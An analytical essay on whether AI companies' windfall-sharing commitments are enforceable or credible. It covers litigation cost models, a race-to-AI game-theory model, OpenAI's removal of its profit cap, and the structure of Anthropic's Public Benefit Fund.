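The firm owes $488 billion for the year. Suppose a lawsuit would cost it $10 billion whether it won or lost, and that it would have to pay in full if it lost. If *p* is the chance of losing, paying is cheaper only when:

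*p* × $488 billion + $10 billion > $488 billion

This requires *p* to exceed 478/488, or about 98%. The last column below shows how large the firm's other losses from refusing would have to be for paying to be cheaper.

| Chance of having to pay in full | Expected cost of refusing | Other losses needed to make paying cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | $488 billion | almost none |
| 90% | $449 billion | $39 billion |
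| 50% | $254 billion | $234 billion |
| 10% | $59 billion | $429 billion |

On financial grounds alone, even a 90% chance of losing in court wouldn't persuade the firm to pay in full, but it might well settle. If both sides gave the distributor a 60% chance of winning, the firm would prefer any settlement below about $303 billion to a trial. A weak claim might therefore lead to a heavily discounted payment more often than to complete default.

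These figures assume that the firm gains nothing from delay, but it would gain if it earned more on the withheld money than the court added in interest. Suppose the case lasts ten years, the firm earns 10% a year on the money, and the court adds 5% a year to the debt. Paying the full judgment would then cost the firm a little over $306 billion in today's terms, so it would refuse to pay even if it was certain to lose. The contract should set interest on late payments at or above the firm's rate of return, although the firm might challenge a very high rate as a penalty.

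Bridge acknowledges leaving out reputation, employees' goodwill and political risk, all of which give the firm more reason to pay. Governments could retaliate with an extra 10% tax on the firm's $5 trillion profit, which would cost it $500 billion a year, more than it owes under the Clause. But a ruling that the Clause was invalid would free the firm from all later payments as well as the current one, and those later payments are worth about $4.9 trillion at a 10% discount rate if they continue forever. A permanent tax could outweigh that gain, but a year of bad publicity is unlikely to.

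### Leike's ten-trillion-dollar legal budget

Cullen O'Keefe (2022) published *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause*, a critique that Leike, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2020. Leike argued that a firm earning $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the Clause for that year alone.

Leike's figure is about five times too high under the illustrative Windfall Function if the firm would avoid only one year's bill. At a GWP of $120 trillion, the firm would owe $1.97 trillion that year and would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. The figure becomes possible if a victory releases the firm permanently, since a bill of that size every year forever has a present value of about $19.7 trillion at a 10% discount rate.

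Leike's broader argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. The drafters have to write the contract before the windfall, on a budget that Leike generously puts at $10 million, and it has to survive a search for loopholes by a firm with trillions at stake. Leike calculated the ratio of the firm's stake to the drafting budget as a million to one, and with the corrected bill it is still nearly 200,000 to one. For comparison, Leike cites the "McLibel" case, in which McDonald's allegedly spent several million dollars against two activists who spent about £30,000 over ten years, a ratio below a thousand to one.

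But this compares a drafting budget with a litigation budget. By the time of a trial, the distributor would have a claim worth up to $1.97 trillion and could try to raise money against it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly replied to Leike that the beneficiaries would also have reason to spend trillions if they could find the funds. Brad West, commenting on O'Keefe's post, added that legal spending has diminishing returns and that beyond some point the result depends on the evidence and the judge. These are good replies about the trial itself, but they help less if the contract contains a real loophole, because the distributor can't rewrite the text after the windfall, however much it spends.

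### Who would bring the claim

Somebody also has to be entitled to sue. The forum writer Larks, in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, doubts that "all humanity" could bring a class action and expects the firm's management to end up controlling the money. This doesn't fit the 2020 proposal very well, because the three possible distributors that O'Keefe and colleagues sketch are all outside bodies: a grant-making fund, a trust for every living person, and a fund that would apply AI to goals such as ending poverty.

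When a commenter pointed this out, Larks replied that the criticism was about how firms would implement the idea in practice, and knew of no firm that had set up a legally binding trust for it. The reply is fair, because several real pledges have no outside counterparty, so there may be nobody with a contract to enforce.

A state attorney general would be a poor substitute. In the United States, attorneys general are usually the only people who can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, but they have little incentive to do so, as O'Keefe and colleagues note. It is also unclear whether their power to supervise charities includes collecting a debt from a company.

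O'Keefe and colleagues also propose guarding against misspending with a "contract plaintiff", an idea from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne. A charity's charter gives this third party the right to monitor the charity's managers and sue them if they fail to advance its purposes. A contract plaintiff could also help if the distributor were too timid, or too friendly with the firm, to demand payment, since abandoning a $488 billion claim would be hard to reconcile with any charitable purpose.

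In reply to comments on Leike's critique, O'Keefe said the worst arrangement would be a very large number of claimants, who would struggle to coordinate. A single named recipient, or a small number, would have more reason to pay to sue. O'Keefe also wants the firm to pay the legal fees of those enforcing the Clause. If the firm had to cover another $10 billion in fees when it lost, the break-even chance in the example above would fall only from 98% to 96%. The main benefit is therefore that the distributor could afford to sue.

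The small payments in the second bracket could also help fund enforcement. NVIDIA's hypothetical $231 million for its last fiscal year would cover a lot of legal fees, if the contract let the distributor keep some of it for that purpose.

O'Keefe's "gold standard" is to turn the right to payment into tradable securities. Investors who bought them would have a financial reason to make the firm pay, though they would presumably keep part of the money meant for the public.

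### A firm more powerful than the courts

Even with a good contract and a determined distributor, a state still has to be willing and able to enforce the judgment. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with wide jurisdiction, giving the distributor an ownership stake in the firm, and giving the distributor access to any AI system that would help the firm in litigation. That access would address an imbalance that money alone might not fix, but the distributor might need a court to make the firm provide it.

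The firm's home government may not want to enforce the Clause either. *England & Wales & Windfalls* points out that the British Parliament could declare the agreement unlawful or take the developer's assets. Ministers who wanted to tax or nationalize the firm might also press the competition authority to find against the Clause. The firm might not resist much, since losing could permanently release it from the debt in return for a fine of at most 10% of its worldwide turnover. The government could then tax profits that would otherwise have gone abroad, and most of the people who lost out would be foreigners with no vote.

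## Incentive models and real pledges: would firms pay?

If courts might be unable to make a very powerful firm pay, it matters whether the firm would want to. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) presents a game-theoretic model in which AI firms gain from promising to share a windfall because the promise makes the race to build AI less dangerous. The model gives firms a good reason to sign, but it assumes that the winner pays. AI companies' actual pledges leave them far more room to change their minds than a Windfall Clause would.

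### A race in which safety costs speed

The model extends an earlier one by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several firms compete to build an AI system powerful enough to transform society. Each firm has a *capability*, which is its speed without precautions. It also chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system causes no disaster if it wins. Precautions slow the firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the firm with the highest score wins.

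A disaster leaves every firm with a payoff of 0. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the firms' "enmity". At *e* = 0 a firm doesn't mind a rival winning, and at *e* = 1 it considers that as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the firms know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which would be worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. So the runner-up stays behind only if:

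(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if its lead Δ is at least as large as the enmity *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

A Windfall Clause adds two quantities. One is the pledged share of the prize, τ. The other is *d*, the firms' "donation enmity": at *d* = 0 they value a donated dollar as much as one they keep, and at *d* = 1 they put no value on it. The losers also get some value from the winner's donations, so losing hurts less, and the firms behave as if their enmity were:

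*e* × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ*d*)

The table applies these formulas to the same race, with *d* set at 0.2.

| Pledged share of the prize | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 52% | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| about 65% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both firms do better with any of these pledges than with none. The leader does best with the smallest pledge that removes the danger entirely, as Bova and colleagues found more generally. But the pledge has to be large, because one at the Windfall Function's 20% rate barely reduces the risk here.

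### Whether the leader would stay in

Firms might also sign before anyone knows who will lead. In the paper's standard case, there are two firms with enmity of 0.5, and each firm's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. Without a Clause, the chance of disaster is about 23% and the average payoff is 0.58. Pledging the whole prize makes the race safe and gives every firm 1 − *d*, so it is worth doing if *d* is below about 0.42. With five firms, the risk rises to about 45% and the limit on *d* rises to about 0.67. In that case, a firm could be better off signing even if it would rather see a rival win than give its own winnings away.

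Bova and colleagues also argue that firms would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead, but their formulas support this only for close races. A leader prefers no Clause whenever the safety it would choose without one, Δ/*e*, exceeds 1 − τ*d*, which is what it would get from a fully safe race with the Clause in place. If the whole prize is pledged and *d* is 0.2, this is true for any lead above 0.4, which occurs in 64% of races in the standard two-firm case. That figure drops to 4% if capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5. In 56% of races in the standard case, the leader is far enough ahead to be completely safe without a Clause, and they acknowledge that such a leader gains nothing from one.

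So in the standard case, the firm most likely to owe the money would usually prefer to leave before the race is over.

### The payment the model takes for granted

The model deducts the donation from the winner's payoff automatically. But by the time a windfall arrives, the firm has already benefited from a safer race. If it could choose again, its payoff would be 1 for keeping everything and 0.87 for honouring the 65% pledge, so it would keep the money. Rivals who foresaw this would go back to competing as if there were no Clause, and the chance of disaster would return to 60%.

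Bova and colleagues call this the largest concern about credibility. They answer that firms with so much to gain have a powerful incentive to find credible ways to commit. That seems right, but the incentive only gives firms a reason to want an enforceable contract, and they would still need to create one.

They also assume that the Clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, that the race has one winner, and that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster. NVIDIA's recent profits don't fit the last two assumptions very well, since the company sells chips to most of the competitors.

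The model is still useful to directors who want to sign, because a lower chance of disaster benefits stockholders, potentially much more than goodwill or easier recruitment does. A board could cite that benefit in good faith if its main rivals were signing too.

### OpenAI's profit cap

In 2019 OpenAI, which had started as a nonprofit, created a "capped-profit" company to raise money from investors. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

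OpenAI's cap on investor returns is probably the closest any AI company has come to a Windfall Clause. OpenAI made the commitment years in advance, and it would cost investors nothing unless returns became extreme. Beyond that point, the nonprofit would take everything, compared with a top rate of 50% under the Windfall Function.

OpenAI removed the cap after six years, in October 2025, when the company became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

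The foundation didn't clearly lose from this exchange. Under the cap, it had to wait until investors had made enormous returns, whereas it now owns a stake that is valuable even if OpenAI is only moderately successful. But it gets much less of the most extreme profits, so the public gave up part of its claim on the outcomes that a Windfall Clause is meant for. Every dollar beyond the investors' caps would have gone to the nonprofit, which now gets 26 cents of it through its 26% stake, plus whatever the warrant adds.

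Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2025 that OpenAI's cap on investors' returns made sense when one company might dominate AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. This is a slightly odd argument for removing the cap, because if competition keeps returns below 100 times the investment, the cap costs investors nothing. It would deter only investors who thought extreme returns were possible, as many presumably did.

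The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, let the restructuring go ahead on conditions, but those conditions did not bring back the cap. The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee kept the power to halt the release of a model. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission. OpenAI must also notify the officials before major changes.

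Even so, the officials had leverage because a charity already owned the rights that OpenAI wanted to change. They would have much less leverage over an ordinary company that had only announced an intention to give.

Ownership also doesn't determine how quickly the public benefits. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's foundation promised $1 billion to build up its grantmaking (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, Associated Press). That is less than 1% of its stake's value at the restructuring. OpenAI has separately proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would hold stakes across many companies and could pay returns directly to people.

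### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its own scheme on October 18, 2026, about a month before it went public. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company will commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may choose to add a further 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns.

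Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, a 5% stake would be worth about $75 billion. Because the fund holds equity, it can be worth a great deal before the company earns much. A Windfall Clause would currently collect nothing from Anthropic, which had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

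However, the growth terms are ambiguous. If each 50% step is measured from the previous one, a tenfold rise in value contains five full steps, and the fund could reach 15% of the company. If each step is 50% of the original baseline, the same rise contains 18 steps, and the fund could reach 41%. Since the board may decide to add nothing, only 5% is guaranteed on either reading.

The founders can probably secure stockholder approval on their own, because they will hold 50.1% of the vote from just before the offering is completed, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic (2026) closed the offering on November 20 at $83 a share. Two days later, Pollard wrote that the company "plans to dedicate" the 5%, which suggests that the transfer was not yet final, although a reporter's choice of verb is weak evidence.

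The most important term is that Anthropic wholly owns the LLC, so issuing shares to it moves no wealth out of the company. The public receives something only when the LLC gives away shares or money, and Anthropic controls the LLC. Pollard and Grantham-Philips add that an LLC has to disclose less than a charitable foundation and is exempt from the rule that foundations distribute at least 5% of their endowment. They quote Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, who said the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future".

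Nobody outside the company seems to have a claim if that future doesn't arrive. The LLC is unlikely to sue its owner, and the people who might benefit have no contract. Anthropic notes, in explaining its Long-Term Benefit Trust, that only stockholders have the right to sue directors, but stockholders who sued would be protecting a gift that reduces the value of their shares.

| Commitment | What triggers a transfer | Who controls the amount | Who receives it | Who could sue for it |
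|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause, as proposed | annual profits above 0.1% of GWP | the contract's schedule | an outside distributor | the distributor |
| OpenAI's cap, 2019 to 2025 | investors' returns above the cap | the investment terms, until OpenAI changed them | the nonprofit | the nonprofit, with attorneys general supervising it |
| Anthropic's fund | stockholder approval, then growth in value | the board, above 5% | Anthropic's own LLC | probably only stockholders |
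| Anthropic founders' pledges | no profit threshold | each founder | causes each founder chooses | probably nobody |

The fund compares fairly well in size with a Windfall Clause. The firm in the 2060 example would owe 9.8% of its pre-tax profit under the Clause. A 5% stake is a claim on 5% of after-tax profit, and a 15% stake could be worth more than the Clause. However, no one outside Anthropic is entitled to the fund's money.

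### The founders' and employees' own pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately said they will give away 80% of their equity, which Pollard valued at $112 billion at the IPO price. That is considerably more than the company's fund. Because the money belongs to the founders, their pledges raise no question about directors' duties, and the company owes nothing under them. If a founder stopped giving, no charity would have an obvious claim unless that founder had signed a binding agreement with it.

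The record of similar promises is mixed. By one count, only 36% of the Giving Pledge's original signers who have died had kept their promise.

Anthropic has said that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good", including both earlier commitments and the new fund. That figure therefore combines promises of very different legal strength. One of the stronger ones may be the company's promise to match employees' gifts of equity with shares of its own. An employee who gives stock away because of the promised match has relied on that promise, as promissory estoppel usually requires. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so the scheme probably isn't operating at full scale yet.

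### Google and Ben & Jerry's

Google made a comparable promise when it went public in 2004. In a letter in the prospectus, its founders said they intended to contribute about 1% of Google's equity and profits, in some form, to a charitable foundation. Google then ran Google.org mainly as a division of the company, which could invest in businesses and lobby as well as make grants. ABC News notes that the motto "Don't Be Evil", which appeared in the same prospectus, was not legally binding. The 1% pledge was more specific than the motto, but "in some form" is so broad that it would be hard to establish whether Google had broken the pledge.

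Ben & Jerry's had a much stronger arrangement. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, the deal gave an independent board the job of protecting its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Seven US states pulled pension money out of Unilever, almost $1 billion in total, according to Fortune (2026), which also reports that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the following months. (The boycott is unlikely to explain all of that.)

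Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to its local licensee so that sales would continue. The independent board sued but did not get the sale reversed. Unilever later removed Ben & Jerry's chief executive and then spun off its ice cream business. Fortune points out that the board could no longer impose costs on Unilever after the spin-off.

This is discouraging for the Windfall Clause, because the board had a contract and was willing to go to court, yet Unilever still got around the board by moving the asset. A firm could escape a badly drafted Clause the same way before its windfall arrived. But the board resisted for years and made its objections expensive for Unilever, whereas an LLC inside the parent company would have had no reason to resist.

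### The case for flexibility

No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause in the form that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, so there is no record of firms keeping or breaking one. The companies that made the pledges described here chose their own terms, and none has yet owed a payment on the scale of a windfall. These cases are too few to show how often a binding clause would fail. But they suggest that firms can come under pressure to rewrite a promise well before any payment is due, since OpenAI dropped its cap because of what investors expected to earn, long before the cap had cost them anything.

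Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, compared Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that, despite their quite different corporate structures, they all end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest", largely because AI development takes so much capital. Anthropic's finances partly support this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had positive cash flow in the first half of the year and $131 billion on hand, but put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Commitments of that size give a board good reason to keep control of its company's charitable fund.

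Formal guardians may not prevent this. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of its board.

The companies argue for discretion on the grounds that nobody knows what AI will do to the economy. Anthropic chose an LLC because it wants to be able to switch between different kinds of giving, and says that "bolder approaches may be needed" if many workers lose their jobs. Mittendorf told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that an LLC can make payments to individuals that a tax-exempt charity cannot. A fund set up in 2026 with narrow purposes could easily be unsuited to the needs of 2040.

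That is a good argument for flexibility in how to spend the money, but a much weaker one for letting the company decide whether to hand it over. Anthropic could irrevocably transfer the 5% to an independent body with very broad purposes, and could replace the board's discretion over each further 2% with a fixed obligation. It would give up some control and might have to accept stricter rules on payments to individuals. The company has promised more details of the fund's structure and governance in the coming months, so it could still choose terms closer to these.
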